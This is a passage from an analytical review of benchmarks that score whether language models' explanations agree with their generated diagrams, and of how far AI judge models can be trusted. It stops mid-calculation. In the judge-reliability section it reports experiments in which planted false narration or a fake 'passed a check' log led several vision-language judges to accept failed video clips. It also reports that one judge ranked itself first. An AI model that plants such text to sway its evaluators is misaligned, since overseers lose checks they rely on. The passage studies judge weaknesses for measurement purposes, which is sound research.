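
### Eight criteria for school problems

In April 2026, Bi, Zhang and colleagues had ten language models explain 230 school problems using both text and diagrams (*EduIllustrate*, 2026). There were 80 problems in maths, 60 in physics, and 30 each in chemistry, biology and geography.

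Each model first wrote an outline that alternated paragraphs of explanation with descriptions of diagrams. It then planned the first diagram in detail and wrote a program to draw it with Manim, a Python library for mathematical illustration. The prompt for every later diagram included this first program, so that shapes, labels and colours would carry over. Finally, a script put the pictures between the paragraphs. The model therefore wrote the text that students read before any diagram existed, and the procedure had no step for revising that text after looking at a finished diagram.

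The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, marked each explanation on eight criteria:

| Criterion | What the judge assesses | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness | Valid reasoning reaches the right answer with no steps missing | Problem, text, correct solution |
| Logical coherence | Conclusions follow from premises | Problem, text |
| Pedagogical effectiveness | Language and teaching method suit the school grade | Problem, text |
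| Typographic clarity | Notation and formatting are clean | Problem, text |
| Diagram–problem alignment | Diagrams show the set-up that the problem describes | Problem, diagrams, surrounding text |
| Element layout | Nothing overlaps and labels are readable | The same, one diagram at a time |
| Visual consistency | Diagrams share colours, labels and style | The same, with each later diagram compared with the first |
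| Text–diagram coordination | References in the text fit the diagrams | Problem, diagrams, surrounding text |

The judge receives the correct solution for only one criterion and never receives a correct diagram. To decide whether a diagram matches the problem, it has to work out what the diagram should look like.

Bi and colleagues convert marks from 0 to 5 into percentages, so a score of 49.2% means an average mark of 2.46, not that 49.2% of the diagrams were right. In practice the scale seems to start at 20%, a mark of 1, because no average for any model, subject or grade is lower.

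The overall score is the geometric mean of the eight criterion scores (the eighth root of their product), so a single low mark reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. The small model Ministral-3-14B completed only one biology problem. It scored 100% for visual consistency, 80% for typography and 20% for everything else, which gives a geometric mean of 29.0%, compared with an ordinary average of 37.5%.

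### Text that fits the wrong diagram

The table below shows scores, in percent, for the criteria most directly related to agreement. The last column shows the percentage of problems for which the model produced a complete explanation.

| Model | Text correct | Diagram matches problem | Text fits diagram | Diagrams consistent | Overall | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 87.6 | 87.4 | 92.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 97.4 |
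| Kimi-K2.5 | 85.2 | 71.4 | 86.2 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.6 | 49.2 | 67.8 | 83.6 | 72.0 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.4 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 84.6 | 68.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83.4 | 39.6 | 55.0 | 88.6 | 65.8 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5 | 59.0 | 44.4 | 63.8 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 57.8 | 96.1 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 39.8 | 24.6 | 45.0 | 83.2 | 43.0 | 74.8 |
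| Mistral-Small-4 | 39.8 | 23.8 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 40.8 | 70.4 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 37.6 | 23.8 | 35.4 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 17.4 |

Qwen3.5-397B wrote the most accurate text of the ten models, so a text-only test would have ranked it first, but its diagrams scored only 49.2% for matching the problem. The judge scored the match between its text and diagrams at 67.8%, almost 19 points higher. The other nine models also scored higher for matching text to diagrams than for matching diagrams to the problem.

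In one published failure, the student has to find the cosine of angle A in a triangle where sides AB and AC are equal and angle C is 72°. The text correctly gives angle A as 36° and its cosine as (√5 + 1)/4, or about 0.81, but the diagrams show a triangle with three visibly different sides. A sentence about side AB or angle C can still refer to something in such a drawing, so the text can seem well coordinated with a picture that contradicts the problem.

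The ME2 benchmark tests more narrowly whether an explanation names the visual elements the solution depends on, such as a particular line or angle. A model could name all of them correctly and still misdraw the triangle, because naming a side doesn't require drawing it at the right length.

Consistency between diagrams says even less about whether they are right. In a physics example, the text correctly gives the height of a column of nitrogen as 3*H*/4, but the first diagram labels it *H* and the second diagram repeats the mistake. A student who takes the starting volume from the picture will get the wrong answer. Since the judge compares later diagrams with the first one, repeating an error costs nothing on this criterion. GPT-5 and Ministral-3-14B have the highest consistency scores, which Bi and colleagues put down to their making fewer diagrams per problem. (The paper's discussion also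 gives GPT-5's 92.0% as its score for text fitting diagrams. In the results table, that score is 63.8%.)

Passing on the first diagram's code seems to improve consistency. When Gemini drew each diagram independently, its consistency score was 77.8% instead of 89.4%, and one explanation showed the same pyramid with two different shapes. The size of the effect is doubtful because the two methods may not have been tested on the same problems. The paper describes a comparison on 50 problems, but the scores it gives for the standard method are identical to those for all 230.

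Tidy diagrams can distract people too. Bi and colleagues present one maths explanation as a high-quality example and praise its consistent use of colour. In the problem, a square of area 25 and a rhombus of area 20 share a side, and the explanation describes the shaded region as the square minus its overlap with the rhombus. It gives the area as 7.5, but the correct answer is 11, another of the answer options. Both shapes have sides of 5, so the rhombus is 4 high and its top side is shifted sideways by 3. It therefore covers 14 of the square's 25 units, leaving 11.

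### Failed runs and a judge that also competes

Bi and colleagues leave failed generations out of the scores. This hardly affects Kimi-K2.5, which completed 98.3% of the problems, but Ministral-3-14B was scored on only about 40 of the 230. If every failure counted as zero, Ministral's overall score would fall from 41.0% to about 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would rise from seventh place to fifth, passing GPT-5 and, narrowly, Qwen3.5-35B. Zero may be too harsh when the text was fine and only the drawing program crashed, but a student who gets no diagram still hasn't received the full explanation.

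The judge is also the top-ranked contestant. To see how much this matters, Bi and colleagues had GPT-5 mark the explanations for 20 of the problems again. The overall scores, in percent:

| Explanations by | Gemini as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 88.8 | 79.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 67.8 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.4 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 81.8 |

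GPT-5 ranked itself first, and Gemini ranked GPT-5 last. Both judges put the other four models in the same order, but the gap between the best and worst of those four was 25 points with one judge and 7 with the other. The order of these four is therefore better supported than the size of the gaps between them.

The two judges differed most on whether the diagram matches the problem, by an average of 1.15 marks, or 23 percentage points. Qwen3.5-397B's 39-point gap between text and diagrams is probably too large to be due to the choice of judge, especially as human experts ranked explanations similarly to Gemini on this criterion. A 10-point gap would be much weaker evidence of a real difference.

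### Written reasoning followed by a picture

In November 2025, *ROVER* (Liang, Chow and colleagues) tested models that generate pixels instead of writing code, both on going from written reasoning to a picture and on going from a picture to a written answer.

The tasks that end in a picture number 908. The model receives an image and an instruction, such as to show what a seedling will look like after three months. It writes out its reasoning and generates the new image. GPT-4.1 then gives three marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers convert to a scale of 0 to 100:

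- The reasoning mark is for logic, knowledge of the subject and completeness.
- The picture mark is for how well the image matches a description of the correct result, and a reference image if there is one.
- The alignment mark is for whether the reasoning and the picture are consistent with each other.

This alignment mark is close to agreement as defined at the start, but two rules make it depend on correctness too. For a high mark, the reasoning and the picture must both show a correct understanding of the task, and the alignment mark can't be more than one point above the picture mark. Suppose a model reasons that the seedling will wilt and then draws a wilted seedling. The words and the picture agree completely, but the picture would earn 1, so the alignment mark could be 2 at most.

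The judge doesn't seem to have applied the limit reliably. It isn't given the picture mark when it rates alignment, so it has to estimate that mark. For the open model UniCoT, the average alignment score in natural science is 30.7 points higher than the average picture score. One mark is worth 20 or 25 points, depending on the conversion, so some alignment marks must have broken the limit.

The best system in the study was the 2025 version of Nano Banana, with these scores:

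| Subject | Reasoning | Picture | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 64.8 | 77.3 | 88.8 |
| Culture and art | 68.1 | 76.6 | 81.9 |
| Common sense | 61.8 | 74.8 | 85.0 |
| Logic and mathematics | 78.6 | 55.1 | 66.1 |

Nano Banana reasoned best in logic and mathematics, where its pictures were worst and agreed least with the reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash show the same pattern. In logic and mathematics, GPT-5 had its highest reasoning score, 75.4, and its lowest score for alignment between pictures and reasoning, 60.2. The open model BAGEL-Think had an even lower alignment score of 26.2 in logic and mathematics, compared with 64 to 78 in other subjects.

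The limit on alignment marks could by itself cause some of this drop. Nano Banana's picture score falls by 22.2 points from natural science to logic, and its alignment score falls by 22.7. But the limit mainly distorts scores when a picture faithfully follows bad reasoning. In logic, the reasoning was mostly good and the pictures were often wrong, so the two would conflict under any sensible rule. The finding is probably real, although the exact alignment score means little.

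The reasoning scores in the other subjects may understate the models' ability. The judge has to give the lowest mark if the written reasoning is empty, and it takes marks off for missing steps. A model that writes two terse sentences and then draws the right picture will appear to draw better than it reasons.

### Pictures drawn on the way to a written answer

Liang and colleagues also set 404 tasks in which the picture comes first and the answer is text. A model might draw the result of a collision before saying where a ball ends up, or fill in the gap in a jigsaw before choosing the missing piece. Each model did the tasks both with and without drawing. Overall accuracy, in percent:

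| Model | Words only | Words and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 40.8 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| BAGEL-Think | 26.7 | 28.4 |
| UniCoT | 26.7 | 27.5 |

Every model did slightly better with pictures, but the largest gain, Nano Banana's 2.8 points, amounts to only about 11 tasks. Nano Banana improved most in visual perception, from 43.7% to 50.0%. In logic and mathematics, Nano Banana gained 2.9 points, UniCoT stayed level and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 2.2.

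Liang and colleagues conclude that flawed pictures are worse than none. A separate test provides some evidence for this. They gave pictures drawn by unified models to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its accuracy rose by 3.5 points on physical prediction and 3.8 on perception but fell by 1.4 on logic, where the pictures were poorest. Nano Banana's result conflicts with this conclusion, because its accuracy rose even though its pictures for logic and mathematics scored just 14.8 out of 100.

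Those same pictures scored 61.2 for alignment with the answer. In this direction, alignment is supposed to measure how much the pictures helped the model reach a correct conclusion, including whether it needed to draw at all. Pictures rated 14.8 seem unlikely to have helped that much, so the judge may have given high scores to answers that sounded as if they followed from the picture.

### Alignment scores and accuracy

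Wen and colleagues tested this second direction on a larger scale in March 2026, using UniG2U-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions in seven categories. Many of the models answered the questions in two ways. In the direct method, the model answers without drawing anything. In generate-then-answer, it first draws an auxiliary picture, such as a geometry figure with extra lines, and then answers with both the original image and its drawing as input.

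Wen and colleagues call GPT-4o's two ratings, each from 1 to 5, Reasoning-Alignment (RA), for the picture, and Answer-Alignment (AL), for the answer. The rubric gives each criterion a weight:

RA = 0.4 × following the drawing instruction + 0.3 × visual quality + 0.3 × relevance to the question

AL = 0.5 × consistency of answer and picture + 0.3 × fit of answer and question + 0.2 × coherence of the reasoning

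The judge returns only one whole number for each score, so the weights guide its judgement and no program applies them.

RA's judge receives the original image, the new picture, the question and the drawing instruction, but not the model's written reasoning or answer. So despite its name, RA doesn't compare the picture with the reasoning. For most of the tasks, the drawing instruction is a template that Wen and colleagues wrote, such as an instruction to draw a ray diagram in optics, so RA mostly measures whether the model drew what the researchers asked for.

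AL measures correctness as well as consistency. In geometry, the judge has to assess whether the answer is mathematically accurate without an answer key. For charts, it checks whether the answer matches the data. This helps explain why ILLUME+ scored 4.41 for AL on charts despite having almost the lowest possible RA. Even with full marks on the other two criteria, its consistency mark would have to average about 3.8 to produce that score. The judge also sees the original chart, so it probably gave credit for answers that ILLUME+ had read from that chart. ILLUME+ answered 58% of the chart questions correctly when it drew first, compared with 80% when it answered directly.

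The next table compares the two scores with accuracy, in percent, for the seven unified models with main results for both methods. The last row compares GPT-4o alone with GPT-4o calling a separate image generator.

| System | RA | AL | Direct | Drawing first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 2.86 | 3.61 | 35.84 | 36.10 | +0.26 |
| MIO | 2.67 | 3.24 | 20.70 | 19.00 | −1.70 |
| OneCAT-3B | 2.29 | 2.99 | 31.15 | 28.80 | −2.35 |
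| Ovis-U1 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 32.15 | 24.19 | −7.96 |
| ILLUME+ | 2.00 | 2.84 | 29.54 | 27.13 | −2.41 |
| OmniGen2 | 1.86 | 2.79 | 31.99 | 31.87 | −0.12 |
| Show-o2 | 1.34 | 2.09 | 31.59 | 26.59 | −5.00 |
| GPT-4o with GPT-image | 3.73 | 4.09 | 38.96 | 35.44 | −3.52 |

Accuracy fell for six of the seven unified models when they drew before answering. The appendices give the same comparison for seven more models, including three not trained to edit images. Across all 14, accuracy fell for 11, and none of the other three gained more than 0.32 points. The most accurate system in the study was Gemini Pro with the image generator Nano Banana Pro, at 60.8%. There is no result for Gemini answering directly, so it is unknown whether the drawings helped.

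Drawing helped some models with puzzles that take many steps. BAGEL's score on mazes rose from 2.1% to 28.1% when it drew the position after every move, and its score on sliding-tile puzzles rose from 0.9% to 19.5%. Ovis-U1's score fell from 13.4% to 0.3% on the mazes and from 33.4% to 0.7% on the sliding-tile puzzles, so the gains on such tasks were less consistent than Wen and colleagues describe.

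The ratings don't predict these changes in accuracy well. Among the seven unified models, those with higher RA scores tended to lose less accuracy, but the rank correlation is 0.5, which could easily arise by chance with seven models. GPT-4o with its image generator had the highest RA score of any rated system but lost 3.5 points. On spatial questions, its pictures scored 4.35 for RA and its answers 4.34 for AL, yet its accuracy was 27%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o alone.

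Drawing helped Show-o2 solve puzzles even though its pictures scored only 1.06 for RA, barely above the minimum. Its maze score rose from 14.2% to 17.8% and its sliding-puzzle score from 13.7% to 18.3%. This is a counterexample to Wen and colleagues' argument that drawing helps only when alignment is good, though good alignment isn't sufficient. The extra steps may have helped despite the bad pictures. Ratings alone can't test that explanation, but an experiment that replaced the pictures and kept the steps could.

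GPT-4o's geometry results show most clearly that a high AL score doesn't mean the answer is right. With the image generator, its answers scored 4.72 out of 5 for AL, but only 27% were correct. If both figures cover the same problems, the wrong answers must have averaged at least about 4.6, even if every correct answer earned a 5. The wrong answers may have agreed with wrong pictures, but the rubric also required the judge to consider whether the answers were mathematically accurate, so the judge must have missed many of the errors.

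### Where the conflicts are, and how many there are

Ratings are good at showing where text and diagrams conflict. Liang's image generators had the most trouble in logic and mathematics. When Qwen3.5-397B drew with code, its diagrams matched the problem best in mathematics, at 54.8%. The gap between its text and diagram scores was widest in physics, where its text scored 93.8% and its diagrams 45.2%. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast makes sense because exact coordinates help to place the corners of a triangle and help much less with which way a force should point. A developer could use such results to decide which diagrams need a human check.

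As with Sora-2's separate accuracies, average ratings only put limits on how often a correct explanation comes with a wrong diagram. Qwen3.5-397B's average ratings for text and diagrams differ by 39.4 points, and the difference on any one problem is at most 100, so the text must have scored higher than the diagram on at least 39% of the problems the model completed. But that share would include problems where the text got a 5 and the diagram a 4, which is hardly a conflict.

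A stricter count would include only problems with full marks for correct text and a mark of 2 or less for matching the diagram to the problem. The published averages, 4.43 for the text and 2.46 for the diagrams, fit almost any result:

- The count could be zero. Suppose the diagrams earn 1 on 27% of the problems and 3 on the rest, and the text earns 5 on 43% and 4 on the rest. Both averages come out right, and every problem with a bad diagram can be one where the text earned 4.
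- The count could be as high as 85%. If that share of the diagrams earns 2 and the others earn 5, the average is again about 2.46, and the text average allows full marks on all of the problems with bad diagrams.

The judge has already marked the text and the diagrams for every problem, so publishing each pair of marks would give the count without a new experiment.

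## How far the raters can be trusted

Any such count depends on the judge model's marks, and the judge can miss a real conflict or report one that isn't there. Researchers test for both mistakes by planting a known error in a correct output to see whether the judge detects it, or by comparing the judge's marks with people's marks on the same outputs. The right verdict on a planted error is certain, but the error may not resemble the ones that models make. People can mark the models' own mistakes, although they don't always agree with each other.

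### How the mistakes distort a disagreement rate

Suppose 20 of 100 illustrated explanations have a diagram that conflicts with the text, and the judge misses 30% of these conflicts and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other explanations. It flags 14 of the 20 real conflicts and 8 of the 80 other explanations, so the measured disagreement rate is 22%.

The flagged rate of 22% is close to the true rate of 20% only because the 6 missed conflicts and 8 false alarms nearly cancel out. Over a third of the flagged explanations (8 of 22) contain no conflict.

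If *p* is the true rate, *m* the share of conflicts that the judge misses and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

reported rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

False alarms matter more as real conflicts become rarer. If a developer cuts the true rate from 20% to 10%, the reported rate falls only from 22% to 16%, and 9 of every 16 flags are false. With no real conflicts, the reported rate would still be 10%.

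Someone who knows both error rates can undo the distortion:

*p* = (reported rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*) = (0.22 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.20.

A judge's error rates have to be measured on material similar to what it will rate, because a judge that rarely misses a wrong colour may often miss a misplaced right angle.

### Tests with planted errors

Measured error rates can be far higher than those in the example. *Blind Frames, Broken Stories* (2026) describes a system that turns scientific papers into short videos and has to check each figure before animating it. The paper planted errors in a set of 70 scientific figures and tested five vision-language models as checkers: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-VL2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-VL. The models rejected up to 86% of the correct figures and missed up to 86% of the planted errors.

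Those two maxima probably come from different models or prompts. A single judge with both rates would flag correct figures six times as often as wrong ones. Two judges, one rejecting almost everything and the other accepting almost everything, would easily produce these rates, but both would be useless for measuring disagreement. If the true disagreement rate were 20%, a judge that caught every conflict but also rejected 86% of the sound figures would report 89%.

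The paper identifies three recurring failures: "knowledge contamination", "spatial insensitivity" and a "chain-of-thought paradox". The first two names suggest that the models relied on their knowledge of the subject instead of on the figure, and overlooked where things were placed. Prompting the models to reason step by step didn't make the checks reliable.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, using more than 4,000 altered outputs that human annotators reviewed. Some were written answers about an image, and others were generated pictures with faults such as a shadow that points towards the light. The judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, missed more than half of the errors in some settings. They did worse on generated pictures than on written answers and had particular trouble with spatial errors.

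Judges did best when they saw the correct and altered versions together and picked the better one. They did worst when they scored one output alone, which is how Bi and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both used their judges. A side-by-side comparison can expose an error in a new diagram only if someone already has a correct version. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since an error counted as missed if the judge's score stayed the same, and a small error may not lower the score by a whole mark. But Khan and colleagues found that judges sometimes described the error in their written justification and still didn't lower the score. Letting the judges reason more didn't consistently help.

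Researchers can also plant errors in replies whose final answer is right. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), a model changes a small detail in a reply's description of the image but keeps the final answer the same. A judge that checks only the final answer will miss every such error.

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested how well nine judges detect errors in written reasoning. Each judge scored a correct piece of reasoning and a copy with one false claim about the image, and passed if it gave the correct version the higher score. Averaged over four datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 87% of the time, and VisualPRM-8B, a small model trained to grade reasoning steps, passed 85%. Five others, including GPT-4o, passed 63% to 65% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed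 50% and Llama-3.2-Vision 48%.

A judge that ignored the image could pass at most half the time, by guessing. Equal scores count as a failure, so guessing often succeeds less than half the time. A judge that gives equal scores to 40% of the pairs and guesses on the rest would pass only 30% of the time. The results near 50% therefore don't prove that those judges ignored the images.

Khanbayov and Kurban also kept the false claim and edited the image to make it true. A judge that uses the image should then change its verdict, but it may fail to because it doesn't notice the edit. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision preferred the correct reasoning every time, yet it scored zero on the editing test. Someone who ran only the editing test would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored the images.

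Researchers can also use real errors instead of planting them. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects inconsistencies that peer reviewers flagged in the text and figures of scientific papers. In one task, the model picks the correct description of the inconsistency from four options. These errors are more natural than planted ones, but every item in the task contains one, so the task can't measure false alarms.

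### When the text outweighs the picture

A judge comparing a paragraph with a diagram has to get the same information out of both. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Same Content, Different Answers* with a benchmark called REST. They gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They counted only the questions that a model could transcribe perfectly from the image, so misread letters can't explain the results.

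GPT-5-mini was the most consistent, giving the same answer to all three forms of a question 90.7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite only 54.3%. Most models were more accurate with text. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, answered 84.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly from text and 77.0% from images. The lowest consistency scores are partly due to weak models whose wrong answers vary. But even a capable judge may draw different conclusions from a paragraph and a picture with the same content, and so could wrongly report that they disagree. The test images contained only printed text, while a diagram also conveys information through lengths, angles and positions.

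Conflicts between text and image are a harder test. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted a false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one case, Kimi-VL could identify the colour of a black cap in a photograph, but it answered red when its reasoning began with a false sentence about the colour. When a written description replaced the photograph, the model overruled the same false sentence and correctly answered black.

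They ran this test on ten open-weight models, with 3,000 questions about photographs (from the GQA dataset), charts and pictures of printed maths problems. To exclude questions that were too hard for a model, they counted only those it answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with a true one. The next table shows how often the models still gave the right answer to these questions when the inserted sentence was false.

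| Material | Recovered, evidence as image | Recovered, evidence as text | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (GQA) | 50% | 86% | 35.5 points |
| Charts | 69% | 79% | 9.2 points |
| Printed maths problems | 78% | 87% | 8.6 points |

On the photographs, nine of the ten models recovered significantly more often with the text than with the image. The exception, Qwen3.6-35B, recovered on 59% of the questions with the image and 52% with the text. The content of the inserted sentence lowered accuracy, because a neutral sentence in the same place left accuracy at 94%. Misreading the photographs does not explain the failures to recover either, because the average recovery rate was only 47.5% even on photograph questions that a model would otherwise have answered correctly with more than 99% probability.

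A judge may well share this weakness, since it also reads a claim and then checks it against a picture. If so, it would tend to miss conflicts when the text sounds right. But the evidence comes from models solving problems rather than judging answers, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect in judges of school diagrams. The gap was much narrower for charts and printed maths, which resemble such diagrams more closely than photographs do. The models tested were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters.

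Whether a model recovers from a false claim also depends on whose claim it is. The false sentence appeared in the model's own reasoning, whereas a judge reads someone else's explanation. When Lyu and colleagues moved the sentence into the user's message, Kimi-VL's recovery rate on photographs rose from 17% to 64%. The rate for Gemma-4-26B, the best of the ten models at correcting its own reasoning, fell from 84% to 37%.

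Telling a model to check can replace misses with false alarms. Lyu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the reasoning, proposing to check the claim against the image. On photographs, this raised recovery for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. But on charts, Qwen3.6-35B recovered less often, and its accuracy after a true statement fell from 100% to 79.6%. Training on examples of successful recovery worked better. It raised InternVL3.5-8B's overall recovery rate from 61.1% to 88.4%, and the model still answered more than 93% of the questions correctly when the statement was true.

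In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two answers to a question about an image was better, with and without the image. Removing the image made little difference. On one benchmark, GPT-4o matched people's choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On another, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%.

GPT-4o seems to have favored more detailed answers. On the benchmark where it scored 66.5%, its accuracy was 59 points lower when people preferred the less detailed answer than when they preferred the more detailed one. Judges often made these mistakes even though they could answer the question correctly when asked directly. A preference for detailed, plausible text may partly explain why GPT-4o also gave high marks to mostly wrong geometry answers in Wen and colleagues' study.

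Newer judges can resist misleading text much better, as Xu (2026) found in *Don't Read the Log*. Xu used 109 generated video clips of two-step actions, such as picking up a mug and then drinking from it. In 59 of them, the second action never happened. Each judge had to decide from the frames whether it had. All six judges did this with the frames alone, with added narration describing the action, and with an added software log recording that the clip had passed a check. The table gives the percentage of failed clips that each judge accepted:

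| Judge | Frames only | With false narration | With false log | With false log and an instruction to ignore text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 37 | 78 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19 | 47 | 90 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 17 | 83 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Narration, the closest match to an explanation printed beside a diagram, more than doubled the misses of all three Qwen judges. The three closed models' misses barely changed, although Claude Opus 5 was tested on only 10 failed clips and GPT-5.5 on only 34. Text can also cause false alarms. Qwen3-VL-32B rejected every clip in which the action had happened when the log recorded that it had not.

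Xu also tried DeepSeek-V4 as a judge that read Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions of the frames instead of seeing the clips. DeepSeek-V4 accepted 6% of the failed clips without the log and 9% with it. So Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions were good enough to expose nearly all the failures, but when Qwen3-VL-8B judged the clips itself with the log in view, it accepted 90% of the failed ones.

Bi and colleagues gave their judge the surrounding text even when it was marking whether a diagram matched the problem. A correct paragraph could therefore have raised the mark of a wrong diagram, though the low marks for many diagrams show that any such effect was limited. One precaution is to have a model describe the diagram before it sees the explanation, then compare the description with the text.

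### Comparing judges with people

Bi and colleagues had 20 raters mark 30 of the illustrated explanations on seven criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The table shows the rank correlation between their marks and those of the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It also shows how well the raters agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

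| Criterion | Correlation of judge and raters | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Diagram–problem alignment | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Typographic clarity | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Pedagogical effectiveness | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Text–diagram coordination | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Visual consistency | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Element layout | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The judge did best on the more objective criteria, where the raters also agreed with each other. On layout and visual consistency, the raters disagreed so much that the judge had hardly any stable human score to match. The judge also tended to overlook overlapping elements and misaligned labels that people spotted easily. Such faults can make a geometry diagram wrong, for example if the label "10" is on the wrong side of the triangle.

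Text–diagram coordination, the criterion closest to agreement between words and pictures, reached a correlation of only 0.66. With 30 explanations, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.8. The raters didn't mark correctness, so the study has no human check on the judge's marks for correct text. Anyone counting correct explanations with wrong diagrams would need that check. The raters were also graduate students assessing the material, so their marks don't measure what a school pupil would learn from a paragraph and a diagram that conflict.

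The results for Gemini may not apply to other judges. On the explanations that GPT-5 also marked, its marks for diagram–problem alignment had a rank correlation of 0.42 with Gemini's.

Liang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with four human experts on 200 outputs from each of three models. The judge and the experts agreed well on image quality but differed more on the criteria that involve reasoning. Liang and colleagues consider the differences acceptable and attribute them to the judge's tendency to hallucinate on complex material. But the reasoning criteria are the important ones for measuring whether a model's answer, reasoning and diagrams agree. GPT-4.1's scores were also fairly close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because two judges can make the same mistakes.

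*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge how faithfully each picture carried out the edit that a model requested, giving marks of 0, 0.5 or 1. Two annotators reviewed 240 cases, rating how reasonable the judge's marks were instead of giving their own. Of their 480 ratings, 70.2% called the mark reasonable, 22.7% partially reasonable and about 7% unreasonable.

This was the lowest result among the four things they checked. Marks for whether the model had requested a relevant edit were fully reasonable in 74.8% of ratings, and marks for whether it used the resulting picture in 79.6%. All these figures may be too high, because it is easier to accept an existing mark than to arrive at the same one independently. On the other hand, Yan and colleagues chose equal numbers of cases from several diagnostic groups, so the sample may contain a larger share of difficult cases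 than usual.

### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. If a judge gave every diagram one mark more than people did, the correlation would be perfect, but the judge would report too few bad diagrams.

A judge can even have a high correlation with people while missing every case of correct text beside a wrong diagram. Imagine 100 explanations. In 60, both the text and the diagram are right, and in 30, both are wrong. In the other 10, the text is right and the diagram is wrong. People pass only the 60 that are entirely right. The judge goes by the text alone, so it also passes the 10 with wrong diagrams:

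| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 60 | 0 |
| People fail | 10 | 30 |

The correlation between the two sets of verdicts is

(60 × 30 − 10 × 0) / √(60 × 40 × 70 × 30) ≈ 0.80.

A judge that never looked at a diagram got a figure nearly as high as the 0.83 for diagram–problem alignment, because the text and the diagram are usually right or wrong together.

Case-by-case agreement is easier to interpret, but it can hide the same problem. In *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models point out flaws in the questions they receive, a panel of judge models matched human annotators on 88% of 180 samples. Cohen's kappa was 0.77, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other (0.79 on a related measure). The panel disagreed with the annotators on about 22 samples, and the overall figure doesn't show how many of those were misses and how many were false alarms.

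To measure both rates, people have to check explanations that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Estimating a miss rate of around 30% to within 10 points requires about 80 real conflicts. If a fifth of the explanations contain a conflict, people would have to check about 400 explanations, more than 13 times as many as Bi and colleagues' raters marked.

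## Checking diagrams by program

When a model draws a diagram by writing code, a program can calculate the angles and lengths from the coordinates. The result is the same every time, and a persuasive paragraph beside the diagram can't sway it as it can sway a judge model. The check has four steps:

1. List the claims in the text about lengths, angles, connections and labels. A language model can do this, turning "the legs meet at a right angle at C" into "angle ACB = 90°".
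2. List the objects in the diagram, meaning the points with their coordinates, the lines, the circles, the labels and the marks. If the diagram came from code, software can run the code and record them. If only an image exists, a vision model has to find them.
3. Turn each claim into a calculation on those objects, with a small tolerance for rounding.
4. Report which claims fail, with the stated and calculated values.

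Most of the calculations are school geometry. The points A = (a₁, a₂), B = (b₁, b₂) and C = (c₁, c₂) lie on one line, for example, if

(b₁ − a₁)(c₂ − a₂) − (b₂ − a₂)(c₁ − a₁) = 0,

because the left side is, apart from its sign, twice the area of triangle ABC. Other tests are easier to forget. A checklist in *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning* (2026) requires that if a solution uses only one branch of a curve, the figure shows only that branch, and that the name of a polygon lists its corners in the order in which they occur around it.

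### A triangle with a misplaced corner

Suppose a model outputs an explanation in which a triangle has legs 5 and 12 meeting at a right angle at C, so its area is ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. The model's drawing code places A at (0, 5), B at (12, 0) and C at (1, 0), joins the points, and puts a right-angle mark at C.

Seen from C, point A is 1 unit to the left and 5 up, and point B is 11 units to the right. The cosine of the angle at C is therefore

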